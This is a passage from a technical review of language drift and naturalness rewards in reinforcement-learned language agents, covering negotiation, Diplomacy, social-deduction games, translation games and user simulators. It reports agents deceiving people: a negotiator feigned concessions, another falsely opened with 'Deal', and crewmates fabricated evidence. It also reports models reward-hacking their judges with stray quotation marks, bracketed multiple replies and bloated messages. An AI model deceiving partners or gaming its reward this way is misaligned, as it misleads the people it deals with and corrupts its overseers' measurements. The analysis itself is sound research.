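Agents for the similar game Werewolf still rely more on selecting among candidates. According to *Beyond What to Say* (2026), Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to choose among actions that a language model proposes. *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (2025) groups the discussion messages from 1,000 games into a few clusters for each role and learns a strategy over the clusters, much as Yarats and Lewis did with codes. It then fine-tunes the language model with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs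 and has a built-in counterpart to the KL penalty.

Research on bargaining has emphasized the outcome. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a trained model with 30 billion parameters earned more than twice the reward of much larger models, including GPT-5.4, and moved from naive bargaining to persuasion during training. Reward alone doesn't show that the persuasion is clear or truthful. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) argues that the reward has to balance good deals against compliance with the negotiation protocol, which includes well-formed tool calls (structured commands that software can read). That requirement doesn't limit drift in the free text around the commands.

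### Fluent messages that mislead

A message chosen for its payoff can be good English and still deceive. In one of Lewis and colleagues' dialogues, the agent valued two hats at 5 points each and everything else at nothing. It first offered the ball in return for all the other items. When the person refused, it gave up the worthless books as if making a concession and got both hats, for the maximum 10 points. Nobody had programmed this tactic. The human training data was mostly honest, so the base model would rarely write a deceptive message, but a selector that scores only points would not reject one for being deceptive. Measures of structural and semantic drift would not detect the deception either, since the opening offer is fluent and, as an offer, makes no false claim.

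The same agents sometimes began a message with "Deal" and then made a different offer, which frustrated people. In the training data, messages that opened this way usually came at the end of a conversation and seldom met further resistance, so the simulated partner tended to give in. Yarats and Lewis found that only agents with rollouts used a similar trick, presenting a new deal as one already agreed.

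The crewmates trained by Sarkar and colleagues made up evidence. Their messages were rewarded for raising the others' suspicion of the real imposter, so a false claim to have seen that player leaving the room with the body could earn as much as a true one. Imposters were trained with the sign of the message reward reversed, so they earned more by leading crewmates to the wrong person. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) makes social influence an explicit training objective, which creates a similar incentive unless the reward also depends on truth.

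Cicero's design does more to make its messages match its moves. Bakhtin and colleagues labelled human messages with intents using a model trained on games from which they had removed the 5% of turns most likely to contain lies. They identified these turns by estimating how likely the other player was to complain afterwards with something like "you lied to me last turn". During play, Cicero bases its messages on the move it intends to make, and Bakhtin and colleagues describe it as "largely honest and helpful". But it revises its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, so it can break a promise that matched its plan at the time. The value filter also discourages it from revealing an attack to the victim, which withholds information but isn't a lie. In calibration, the check for messages that contradict the planned move caught 65% of the known mismatches, in a sample of only 20.

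## What does rewarding likelihood under a language model preserve?

The other family of remedies trains the model with an extra reward term. The simplest such term is the log probability that a fixed language model assigns to the message. It preserves grammar well but meaning much less well, and without an entropy term it favours a single bland sentence. The main evidence comes from a translation game in which Lee and colleagues compared a speaker's English messages with human captions. Policy-gradient fine-tuning damaged the English, and the likelihood reward undid roughly 60% to 85% of that damage, depending on the language model's training text. It also improved the final translations.

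### The best policy repeats one sentence

With $p_{\mathrm{LM}}$ for the fixed language model, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\pi}\big[r(m) + \beta \log p_{\mathrm{LM}}(m)\big].$$

If $r$ is fixed, this is an average of fixed message scores. An average can't exceed the highest score, so the best policy is to send the highest-scoring message every time. In a game, there is one such message for each input. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible sentence.

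*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) describes the same problem in a network that writes melodies. The simplest version of the method rewards notes that follow the rules of music theory and are probable under the original network. The trained network learns a deterministic policy, which always continues a given opening with the same note.

Adding entropy prevents this. The entropy of a policy, $H(\pi) = -\sum_m \pi(m)\log\pi(m)$, is larger the more evenly the policy spreads its probability over messages. If it enters the objective with the same weight $\beta$, the result is

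$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log p_{\mathrm{LM}}] + \beta H(\pi) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{LM}}).$$

The likelihood reward is therefore a KL penalty without its entropy term. With the full KL penalty, the optimal distribution over messages is proportional to $p_{\mathrm{LM}}(m)\,e^{r(m)/\beta}$, by the argument given earlier for the base model.

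If the entropy has a separate weight $\alpha$, the optimum becomes proportional to $p_{\mathrm{LM}}^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r/\alpha}$. For example, setting $\alpha$ to half of $\beta$ squares the language model's probabilities, so if two sentences have equal reward and one was twice as probable as the other, it becomes four times as probable. As $\alpha$ shrinks to zero, the policy again concentrates on a single sentence.

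The next table gives an invented example in which only the hat distinguishes the target picture from the distractor. The last four columns show how often the optimal speaker sends each message.

| Message | $p_{\mathrm{LM}}$ | Task reward | Likelihood reward, $\beta=0.1$ | KL penalty, $\beta=0.1$ | Likelihood reward, $\beta=0.5$ | KL penalty, $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is outside | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0% | 6% | 100% | 52% |
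| Jenny is outside | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0% | 3% | 0% | 26% |
| Jenny is wearing a hat | 0.10 | 0.95 | 100% | 91% | 0% | 21% |

With the likelihood reward, the speaker changes abruptly, at a $\beta$ of about 0.25, from always sending the useful sentence to never sending it. With the KL penalty, the change is gradual.

In theory, the KL penalty rules out collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) notes that the optimum of the penalized objective gives some probability to every output the reference model can produce. But a real network may be unable to represent that optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training with a small $\beta$ then tends to concentrate on a narrow set of successful outputs, though it offers this as a qualitative prediction.

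### Why probable text is often bland

The log probability of a message is a sum over its words, so adding a word to make the message more specific lowers the likelihood reward. If "a jacket" is 20 times as probable as "a black jacket" in some context, including "black" lowers the reward by $3.0\beta$. The optimal speaker includes the word only if it raises the task reward by more than that. For the same reason, the likelihood reward favours short messages. *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer using Language Models as Discriminators* (2018) reports that its language model favoured short sentences, and that training needed two adjustments to avoid overly short outputs.

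The most probable text under a language model isn't even good English. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, asked 146 people to rate sentences that covered a wide range of probabilities under GPT-2. Ratings rose with log probability up to about −58 and then fell. A reasonable continuation of a sports report had a log probability of −74, while one that mostly repeated the prompt had a log probability of −14. Fewer than 0.5% of GPT-2's own samples lay above the turning point, so ordinary sampling seldom produces such text, but training on a likelihood reward pushes towards it.

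*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found a similar pattern in a handful of examples scored by a newer model, OLMo2-13B. The model assigned the lowest perplexities to a repetitive text and a well-formed but very simple one, and the highest to a well-formed sentence that used the word "carrot" in an unusual way.

The clearest test of leaving out the entropy term comes from *A Probabilistic Formulation of Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2020). Their networks rewrite a sentence in another style, for example by turning a negative restaurant review into a positive one. They trained one version with a KL penalty towards a language model of the target style and another with only the likelihood part of that penalty. Without the entropy term, the system repeatedly wrote "I love this place". The perplexity of its reviews was about 9 in one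 direction and 13 in the other, far below the 32 and 22 of real reviews. Their BLEU score against human rewrites was 12.4, compared with 18.7 for the full version. For changing the formality of text, the scores were 8.6 without the entropy term and 18.5 with it. But both versions scored 10.8 at imitating Shakespeare, so leaving out the entropy term doesn't always cause a collapse.

A reward can favour probable text even without an explicit likelihood term. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators tend to prefer answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even among equally correct ones. A reward model trained on their choices can also score such answers higher.

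### From French to German through English

In the game that Lee and colleagues designed, the speaker reads a French image caption and writes an English message. The listener reads only the message and writes a German caption. Both are small recurrent networks that first learned to translate by training on transcripts of TED talks. They then trained together by playing the game on Multi30k, a set of about 30,000 images with captions in all three languages.

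The speaker's task reward is $\log p_B(\text{German} \mid m)$, the log probability that the listener gives to the human German caption after reading message $m$. The speaker learns from this reward with REINFORCE, while the listener is trained with supervision to produce the German caption from the message it receives. The human English captions are not used in the task reward but serve as references for measuring drift. The BLEU score of the messages against these references measures how far the English has moved, and the BLEU score of the listener's German captions measures how well the pair does its task.

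Three details affect the results. First, the speaker tended to repeat the same word indefinitely because the task reward didn't encourage it to end a message, so Lee and colleagues cut off each message at the length of the French sentence. Second, they added a separately weighted entropy bonus for each word, so their likelihood reward isn't exactly a KL penalty. Third, they used only the German score to decide when to stop training, so they weren't selecting for good English.

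The table shows the scores, with standard deviations over three training runs in brackets. The language models learned from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, or from the image captions in the COCO dataset.

| Training | English BLEU (messages) | German BLEU (task) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Speaker frozen, listener trained | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Policy gradient, task reward only | 12.38 (0.67) | 24.51 (1.48) |
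| With image reward | 14.20 (1.58) | 26.23 (1.08) |
| With WikiText likelihood | 21.63 (1.25) | 26.88 (0.12) |
| With WikiText likelihood and image reward | 23.65 (1.91) | 27.87 (0.15) |
| With COCO likelihood | 25.05 (1.40) | 27.66 (0.34) |
| With COCO likelihood and image reward | 26.24 (0.28) | 27.86 (0.24) |
| Direct French-to-German translation | – | 30.73 |

Plain fine-tuning, which trains both the speaker and the listener, raised the German score by 8.2 points but lowered the English score by 14.8. Training only the listener, with the speaker frozen, raised the German score by 6.1 points and left the English unchanged. Training the speaker as well therefore added only 2.1 points of German.

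The choice of training text for the language model made a large difference. COCO captions gave better English than Wikipedia, and a model trained on both plus a third set of captions scored in between, at 23.60. A likelihood reward pulls the speaker towards the kind of English the language model was trained on. The references were also captions, so part of COCO's advantage may come from matching their style.

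### "Punk", repeated words and stray quotation marks

One model used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 validation examples whose English reference contained "child". "Punk" never referred to a child in the training data, so the agents must have invented this use during the game. For a picture of a child sitting on a rock, the message began "a punk sitting sitting on on", and the listener correctly translated it as "ein kind sitzt auf einem felsen". Lee and colleagues saw such switches mostly with plain policy-gradient training, less often with the likelihood reward, and never with the likelihood and image rewards together.

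Plain fine-tuning also produced a lot of repetition. One message ended with "table" six times in a row. On the validation captions, an average of 65% of the words in a message were distinct, down from 87% before fine-tuning. The repetition may help the listener. The fine-tuned speaker also used fewer of the most common English words.

The likelihood reward caused the opposite problem. It made frequent words too frequent and reduced the vocabulary on the validation captions from 2,867 different words before fine-tuning to 2,438. In a small case of reward hacking, the speaker also began to add quotation marks to the ends of its messages. Quotation marks are very common in the texts that language models learn from but rare in image captions, so they earned reward without describing anything.

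### Grammar without meaning

Lee and colleagues used the TED talks to check which parts of the language were preserved. For each word class, they counted how often the speaker produced a word that appeared in the human reference.

| Word class | Task reward only | With likelihood | With likelihood and image reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to" | 22% | 55% | 62% |
| Determiners, such as "the" | 57% | 72% | 74% |
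| Nouns | 38% | 39% | 43% |
| Verbs | 17% | 18% | 26% |
| Adjectives | 32% | 21% | 33% |

The likelihood reward restored many small grammatical words but hardly any nouns or verbs, and it made the speaker lose adjectives. The count treats a good synonym as a miss, so it understates how much meaning survived. Even so, this is the pattern one would expect from a reward that penalizes every specific word.

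One of the captions describes an old man in a black jacket. The speaker trained with the likelihood reward described a man "in a jacket", and the German also lacked the colour. When the image reward was added, the colour reappeared in both languages.

$\log p_{\mathrm{LM}}(m)$ depends on the message but not on the French sentence. If the speaker swapped its messages for two captions, describing a sleeping man as a running dog and a running dog as a sleeping man, the average likelihood would stay the same. The task reward would discourage the swap at first, but the listener is still learning and could adapt to it. A KL penalty towards the pretrained speaker would discourage the swap more strongly, because that speaker's probabilities depend on the French sentence.

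A likelihood reward discourages some changes of meaning. "Punk" is rarer than "child", so using it in ordinary captions lowers the likelihood. But exchanging two words that are about equally common in the same contexts, such as "left" and "right", barely changes the likelihood.

Xia, He and colleagues (2016), in *Dual Learning for Machine Translation*, noted this limitation in an earlier translation game. The agent that receives a translated message can check whether the message is a natural sentence but can't verify the translation without seeing the original.

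### Checking the message against a picture

The image reward of Lee and colleagues adds a term that does depend on what the message is about:

$$R = \log p_B(\text{German} \mid m) + \beta_{\mathrm{LM}} \log p_{\mathrm{LM}}(m) + \beta_G \log p_G(\text{image} \mid m).$$

Here $p_G$ comes from VSE++, a model that represents pictures and sentences as points in a shared space. It learned from human captions to place each sentence closer to its own picture than to others. The reward is higher when the message fits the French caption's picture better than it fits other pictures. In effect, this is a listener reward, but the listener doesn't change during the game. VSE++ can't learn along with the speaker that "punk" means "child", so a message that uses the word that way should fit a picture of a child less well.

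The image reward improved the English by 1.1 to 2.0 points with all four language models that Lee and colleagues tried. For any single language model, the gain is about the size of the variation between runs. Their significance test (p < 0.02) doesn't account for this variation because it compared sentences from one run of each system. The consistent gain across the four models and the recovery of verbs and adjectives are better evidence that the reward helps.

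With the image reward alone, the English scored 14.20, barely above plain fine-tuning. A list of the right nouns can match a picture well, so this reward doesn't replace the likelihood reward. Agents trained with the likelihood reward alone wrote messages that were slightly more probable under the WikiText model than those of agents trained with both rewards, but further from the human captions.

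The method needs a picture for every training message and a model that can judge whether the two match. It can't do much for content that no picture shows, such as a price or a promise. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) object in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* that this extra supervision makes such rewards less suitable for general tasks, and test an alternative that doesn't need it on the same game.

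### Better English and better German

Constraining the speaker also improved task performance, with every naturalness reward raising the German score above that of plain fine-tuning. The gain was 2.4 points with WikiText likelihood and 3.4 with COCO likelihood and the image reward, and the results varied less between runs. Lee and colleagues suggest that the constraints kept the messages within a smaller and more stable space. The listener had also learned to translate real English sentences into German, so it could make more use of that training while the messages still resembled English. The extra models added outside information too, although the WikiText model had none specific to captions.

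The game of Xia and colleagues also improved messages and task performance together. One network translates an English sentence into French and another translates it back, or the game starts from a French sentence and runs in the opposite direction. The reward is mostly the log probability of recovering the original sentence, plus a language-model term with a weight of just 0.005. Training raised the BLEU score of the English-to-French translations, which serve as messages in half the games, from 29.92 to 32.06. The language-model term probably wasn't the main protection against drift, because its weight was so small. Early in training, half of each batch consisted of human translations. Because games start in both languages, each network also regularly reads real sentences as well as its partner's messages.

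These results don't settle whether a naturalness reward works better than selection, because Lee and colleagues didn't test a reranker that chose messages by task value. In their closest baseline, the pretrained speaker generated several English messages and the pretrained listener translated from all of them at once, without choosing among them. This raised the German score only from 16.30 to 16.95, and neither network was trained on the game.

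A reranker would also be harder to build here than in a referential game, where the speaker knows the target. The task value of an English message is the probability of the correct German caption given that message, which can't be computed for a new sentence because the correct caption is unknown. The reranker would have to estimate that value, perhaps by checking how well the French can be recovered from the message. A fair test would combine the reranker with the frozen speaker and a trained listener, starting from scores of 27.18 in English and 22.37 in German. It would also ask people to read the messages, which Lee and colleagues' evaluation did not do.

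## Can a learned judge of human-likeness serve as a reward?

A learned judge can serve as a reward for human-likeness if training can't easily exploit its mistakes. *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest comparison of judges. It used an automatic detector to measure how often conversations passed as human. With a discriminator that was retrained as the speaker changed, conversations passed about as often after reinforcement learning as before it. With a fixed discriminator or a prompted language model as the judge, they passed less often than with no naturalness reward. Experiments with these rewards have mostly measured whether text sounds human, rather than whether people can understand it.

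### What a discriminator adds to a likelihood reward

A likelihood reward comes from a model of human text alone. A discriminator learns from human text and from the speaker's own messages, so it can pick up whatever sets the two apart. Let $p_H(m)$ be the probability that a person would write message $m$ in a given context, and $\pi(m)$ the probability that the speaker would. If the discriminator learns from equal numbers of human and speaker messages, the best possible estimate that $m$ is human is

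$$D(m) = \frac{p_H(m)}{p_H(m) + \pi(m)}.$$

For a perfect, up-to-date discriminator, the log odds, $\ln\frac{D}{1-D}$, equal $\ln p_H(m) - \ln \pi(m)$. Their average over the speaker's messages is $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p_H)$. Using the log odds as a reward would therefore penalise KL divergence from human language itself, including the entropy term that a likelihood reward lacks.

This works only while the discriminator is up to date. Suppose people write a certain sentence 10% of the time in some context and the speaker writes it 2% of the time. The discriminator scores it at 0.83, so training makes the sentence more common. Once the speaker writes it 90% of the time, a retrained discriminator would score it at 0.10, and training would make it less common. A fixed discriminator would still score it at 0.83, so training without an entropy term can collapse onto a single message, as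 it can with a likelihood reward.

### The adversarial loop

Li, Monroe and colleagues used this kind of reward for conversation in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2017). They argued that no hand-written reward could cover everything that makes a reply good. Their speaker was a recurrent network that had learned from subtitles how to reply, and their discriminator took both the preceding turns and the reply as input. Training repeats four steps.

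1. Take a real conversation with its human reply, and have the speaker write its own reply.
2. Update the discriminator to label the first reply as human and the second as machine-written. Do this five times with fresh examples.
3. Have the speaker write another reply, and use the discriminator's probability that it is human as the reward for one REINFORCE update.
4. Update the speaker once on the human reply by ordinary supervised learning.

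Without the fourth step, the speaker's perplexity soared after a few hours of training. Li and colleagues explain that if the speaker gets worse, the discriminator soon recognises all its replies as machine-written. Every reply then receives a low reward, which gives the speaker no information about what a good reply looks like. The supervised updates supply that information, as they did for the negotiation agents of Lewis and colleagues.

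Plain REINFORCE gives every word in a reply the same reward. Li and colleagues therefore completed each partial reply five times and averaged the discriminator's scores, which gave each word its own reward. They report better replies than ordinary supervised training produced. Part of their evidence is how often the replies fooled a separately trained discriminator, a test of whether they sound human.

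Another way to stop the discriminator from getting too far ahead is to update it only when the model is already fooling it. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) does this for a model that writes chords, adding a discriminator reward of $-\ln(1-D)$ to the task reward. It updates the discriminator only when the average of this reward over the last three model updates exceeds 1, which for a single piece corresponds to a $D$ of about 0.63.

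Not every judge needs to be retrained as the speaker changes. A prompted judge is a general language model given written instructions for rating human-likeness. It needs no training data, but it can only apply what the instructions and a few examples convey. A trained discriminator can learn to recognize habits that nobody has listed, but if it is kept fixed, it has learned only from the faults the speaker had at the start. A score built from explicit traits, such as short replies or informal spelling, lets researchers see what they are rewarding, though training can exaggerate those traits.

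### UserLM-2.0

Gul and colleagues revived adversarial training for UserLM-2.0, an 8-billion-parameter model that plays the human user in a chat with an AI assistant. They say researchers had largely abandoned the method once large language models arrived. Developers use such simulators to test assistants. The model's task is to convey a set of wishes over several messages while writing as real users do.

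They first trained the model by supervised learning on real users' messages from WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations. This starting model wrote fairly natural messages but often left out part of the task. They then applied policy-gradient training with the reward

$$r = r_{\text{quality}}\,\big(r_{\text{coverage}} + r_{\text{naturalness}} + r_{\text{termination}}\big).$$

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats an earlier message or starts writing the assistant's part, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the task's sub-goals that the messages express, as judged by a language model. Naturalness is 1 if the discriminator gives the conversation more than a 50% chance of being real, and 0 otherwise. Termination is 0.2 if the simulator ends the conversation after covering everything, −0.2 if it ends the conversation too early, and 0 if it never does.

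A conversation that covers four of five sub-goals, passes the discriminator and then stops earns 0.8 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.6, more than the 1.2 earned by one that covers all five, stops correctly and fails the discriminator. Gul and colleagues gave the simulator a vaguer version of the task than the one used to score coverage, to discourage it from just paraphrasing its instructions.

The discriminator has 395 million parameters and reads the task description and the user's messages. Gul and colleagues left out the assistant's messages because the assistant used in training wrote so differently from the original assistants that those messages alone were enough to identify the simulated conversations. They retrained the discriminator every 25 steps of the 156-step run. Half of the training tasks came from the latest 25 steps and half from earlier ones, so that it would keep recognising the simulator's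 earlier behaviour. Each new discriminator could identify conversations from earlier in training, and the simulator then learned to fool it too.

With a fixed discriminator, the simulator earned the maximum naturalness reward within 75 steps by writing much longer messages in fewer turns, which real users don't do. The next table compares the alternatives on 2,000 test tasks, with four conversations for each.

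| Training | Specific | General | Pangram | Pass rate | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 25.3 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| No naturalness reward | 6.6 | 21.0 | 34.4 | 42.0% | 20.7% |
| Fixed discriminator | 0.8 | 3.2 | 10.1 | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Prompted judge, rating from 1 to 5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 13.1 | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| Prompted judge, choosing between two | 1.0 | 4.9 | 23.1 | 24.5% | 7.0% |
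| Retrained discriminator (UserLM-2.0) | 9.4 | 36.1 | 59.2 | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 96.4 | 84.3 | 85.1 | 100% | 80.2% |

The first three columns show three detectors' average scores, from 0 to 100. For the specific score, Gul and colleagues trained a new discriminator for each simulator to recognise that simulator's conversations, which makes it the strictest test. If a simulator were indistinguishable from real users, this discriminator would do no better than chance, and the score would be around 50. The general score comes from one discriminator trained on conversations from all the simulators. Pangram is a commercial detector of AI-written text that was not trained on this dataset.

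A conversation counts towards the pass rate if at least one of the three detectors scores it at 50 or more. It is valid if it also passes the quality check, ends properly and covers at least 80% of the sub-goals.

The pass rate is lenient because a conversation needs to fool only one detector. Reinforcement learning raised it slightly, from 68.2% to 71.8%, but among the detector scores only Pangram's rose. The specific score fell from 25.3 to 9.4 and the general score from 50.7 to 36.1. In a run without the coverage and termination rewards, 81.2% of conversations passed, although the specific score was only 2.7 and the general score 15.3. Gul and colleagues say that their method improves task performance without sacrificing naturalness, which holds for the pass rate but not for the scores from the two detectors trained on this kind of conversation.

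Each simulator's specific score comes from a different discriminator, so the fall to 9.4 could reflect a few telltale habits rather than a general loss of naturalness. But the general score, which comes from the same discriminator for every row, also fell. One measurable habit is wordiness. Real users used a median of 34 words for each sub-goal they expressed, compared with 54 for the starting model and 59 for UserLM-2.0.

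The retrained discriminator improved all three scores compared with reinforcement learning without a naturalness reward, so it prevented much of the drift that training for the task would have caused. The fixed discriminator and the prompted judges made all three scores worse than leaving the reward out. With the prompted judges, messages eventually averaged as many as 400 words.

Most of the rise in valid conversations came from doing the task better. Average coverage rose from 76.0% to 88.0%, the share of conversations that ended properly from 62.5% to 82.8%, and the share that met the quality check from 75.9% to 89.8%.

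### Drawing again instead of training

Selection might make the reinforcement learning unnecessary if it could find the valid conversations that the supervised model already produces. Gul and colleagues didn't test this, but their figures allow a rough comparison. If each conversation independently has a probability $p$ of being valid and the checker never makes a mistake, finding a valid one takes $1/p$ draws on average. The values in the table below are calculated from their results.

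| Tasks | Model | Valid | Average draws needed | Chance of a valid one in 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Supervised only | 27.8% | 3.6 | 99.9% |
| All | UserLM-2.0 | 46.2% | 2.2 | nearly 100% |
| Seven sub-goals | Supervised only | about 3% | about 33 | 46% |
| Seven sub-goals | UserLM-2.0 | 12.6% | 8 | 93% |

The published 3% is rounded, so the true number of draws for the supervised model on the hardest tasks could be from 29 to 40.

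Training saves between one and two draws per valid conversation on average tasks and about 25 on the hardest. Selection and training can also be combined, since a selector can choose among UserLM-2.0's conversations.

Selection would stay closer to the supervised model. If each sampled conversation passes with probability $p$, sampling until one passes moves the distribution $-\ln p$ nats from the supervised model, or about 1.3 nats on average tasks. The selected conversations would probably keep more of that model's advantage on the specific and general scores, but nobody has measured this.

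The assumptions favour selection. Tasks with the same number of sub-goals vary in difficulty, which raises the average number of draws above $1/p$. For a task that the model never completes, no number of draws is enough. A real checker also makes mistakes, and drawing more samples makes it more likely that one will exploit a mistake. Finally, an agent can restart a whole conversation with an AI assistant in a simulator, but not one with a person.

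### Prompted judges that failed and one that worked

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, found that a prompted judge's scores can rise while the model being trained becomes less humanlike. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write the next line of everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. A second copy of the same model compared each generated line with the real one and rated how similar its meaning was and how much of the same information it contained. The judge therefore rewarded similarity to one human reply rather than naturalness itself.

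They had also tried ratings of style and intent. On these, even the strongest judge they tested, Claude Opus 4.5, had correlations of only about 0.35 with human ratings, so they left style and intent out of the reward. The two ratings they kept had correlations above 0.5.

Gandhi and colleagues then measured the average log probability that each trained model gave to the real human replies, and had two people compare 100 of its lines with the real ones. Higher is better in both columns.

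| Training | Log probability of real replies | Chosen over the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge reward | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge reward, with reasoning first | −10.2 | 0% |
| Supervised on real replies | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Likelihood of the real reply, with reasoning first | −1.24 | 49.75% |

When the model replied without reasoning first, the judge reward raised the KL divergence from human language to the model by about 0.8 nats, which is language drift by Sullivan and Koller's definition. The figure for replies written after reasoning is harder to interpret, because the probability of a reply also depends on the reasoning before it.

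The method in the last row also uses reinforcement learning, but without a judge. It rewards the model's reasoning for making the real reply more probable and trains the model to predict that reply. The failure therefore wasn't due to reinforcement learning or reasoning alone.

The models trained against the judge wrote very long replies, repeated recent lines and asked needless questions. Some put several possible replies in brackets in one line, presumably because this raised the chance that one would match. Filters and a length-based reward stopped some of these tricks, but new ones replaced them. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, so a stronger judge might have helped, but Opus 4.5 was too expensive to use in training.

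The results of Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, give some support to this idea. Their judge, Qwen3.5-397B, has 397 billion parameters. It reads a user's earlier messages, the real reply and a candidate, then gives a score $s$ from 1 (the real reply is clearly the human one) to 7 (the candidate is). The reward is

$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}.$$

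With the cap, a score of 7 earns no more than a score of 5. In early experiments, the speaker had learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than real ones, which Wang and colleagues took as a sign of reward hacking. They also penalised replies that differed too much in length from the real one, and started from a model already trained on real replies.

In the study, 360 people saw pairs of replies, one from a real user and one from a model, and tried to pick out the real user's. They made 600 judgements for each model on each type of conversation. The table shows how often they chose the model's reply instead, with margins of error of about 5 points.

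| Training | Chats with AI assistants | Reddit discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 49% | 41% |
| Judge reward for similarity to the real reply | 50% | 52% |
| Judge reward for human-likeness | 57% | 50% |

On Reddit, both judge rewards brought the model from below chance to about 50%, where people can't tell its replies from real ones. The human-likeness reward did no better there than the similarity reward. In the chats, the supervised model was already at 49%, so the rise to 57% meant that people picked the model's replies as human more often than the real ones. That may be a mild version of the effect the cap was meant to prevent, though people did agree with the judge about which replies seemed human.

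These results show that a prompted judge can work, so the failures in Gul and colleagues' comparison don't rule out the method. Their judges used a 9-billion-parameter model, and when they tested the prompt for the judge that chose between two conversations, it picked the real conversation only 71% of the time. Their simulators also wrote whole conversations, which gives a speaker more room to exploit a judge than a single reply does. Nobody has varied the size of the judge, the cap and the length penalty separately, so it isn't clear which made the difference.

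### A judge that ignores the conversation

A discriminator may also learn to rely too much on style. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained an AI companion using a reward model that had learned to tell human messages from machine-written ones. When the reward model was trained on isolated messages, it put too much weight on style, so the companion learned to write messages that sounded human but didn't make sense in the conversation. The paper calls this reward hacking.

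The likelihood reward in Lee and colleagues' translation game had a similar weakness. It restored small grammatical words but few of the nouns and verbs. In both cases the score didn't depend on what the message was supposed to be about.

Echo-N1 added two kinds of training example to correct this. The first kind took human conversations and replaced only the last reply with a machine-written one, so the reward model had to judge the reply in its context. The second swapped the last user message between two conversations and kept the replies, so a reply in a human style no longer fitted what came before it. These examples teach the reward model to check for coherence, which is closer to understanding than style is, but a coherent reply can still be wrong or too vague to act on.

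### Scores built from explicit traits

In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) tried to make the judge's criteria explicit. They started with 557 Turing-test games, in which a person chats with a human and an AI and has to tell them apart. GPT-5 read the two conversations from each game, guessed which one was with the human and gave its reasons. Hasan et al. condensed 2,735 reasons into 32 statements, such as "Uses lowercase texting style", and later kept the 16 most informative.

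To score a new conversation, a language model rates its agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. The score is a weighted sum,

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{16} A_i W_i + b,$$

where $A_i$ is a rating and the weights $W_i$ and constant $b$ come from a logistic regression that separates the humans from the AIs in the games. This simple classifier was right 77% of the time on those games, compared with 55% for the people who had played them.

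Brief, casual replies have the largest positive weight, 1.37, and small typos and informal grammar have a weight of 0.71. "Uses natural, idiomatic phrasing" has a weight of −0.73. Hasan and colleagues explain that the weights reflect how well each trait separated humans from AIs in this data, and were not forced to be positive. That may be reasonable for classification, but using the score as a reward would encourage less natural phrasing. Lowering the rating for natural phrasing from 4 to 2 raises the score by 1.45 if the other ratings stay the same.

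They used the score to rank conversations written by several models, then trained on pairs from that ranking with direct preference optimisation, so this isn't a test of policy-gradient training. The conversations were medical visits in which the model played the patient. In the evaluation, 69 people played the doctor with two chatbots at a time and said which seemed more human. The trained version of Qwen2.5-14B won 61.8% of its comparisons, the original version 53.6% and GPT-4o-mini 34.3%, counting ties and uncertain choices as partial wins.

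The trained version leads the original by about 8 points, on roughly 200 comparisons for each. The paper reports no margins of error, and a gap this size could be due to chance. The rates also combine results against different opponents, so 61.8% isn't the rate at which the trained model beat the original.

The explicit traits did reveal what training changed. The same model shifted most towards brief, casual replies, the trait with the largest weight. Its ratings on several traits also varied less after training, so the conversations were more alike in those respects.

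In *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) base the reward on ten traits for private messaging in Chinese, including some that concern the whole conversation. A serious failure, such as admitting to being an AI or contradicting the assigned character, sets the score to zero. Otherwise, the reward gives more weight to the traits on which the speaker is currently weakest, which should reduce the incentive to exaggerate one easy trait. Their trained 27-billion-parameter model met a strict standard in 39% of test cases, compared with 32% for the best model they hadn't trained. A language model scored the test on the same ten traits as the reward, so the result doesn't show whether people would notice the improvement.

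### Sounding human and being understood

The three human evaluations measured whether text sounds like a person. Wang and colleagues' participants identified the real user's reply, Gandhi and colleagues' annotators chose the more natural and appropriate line, and Hasan and colleagues' participants chose the partner who seemed more human. None of the participants or annotators had to act on a message. Gul and colleagues' coverage score comes closest to measuring understanding because it measures whether the messages convey the task, but a language model reads them instead of a person.

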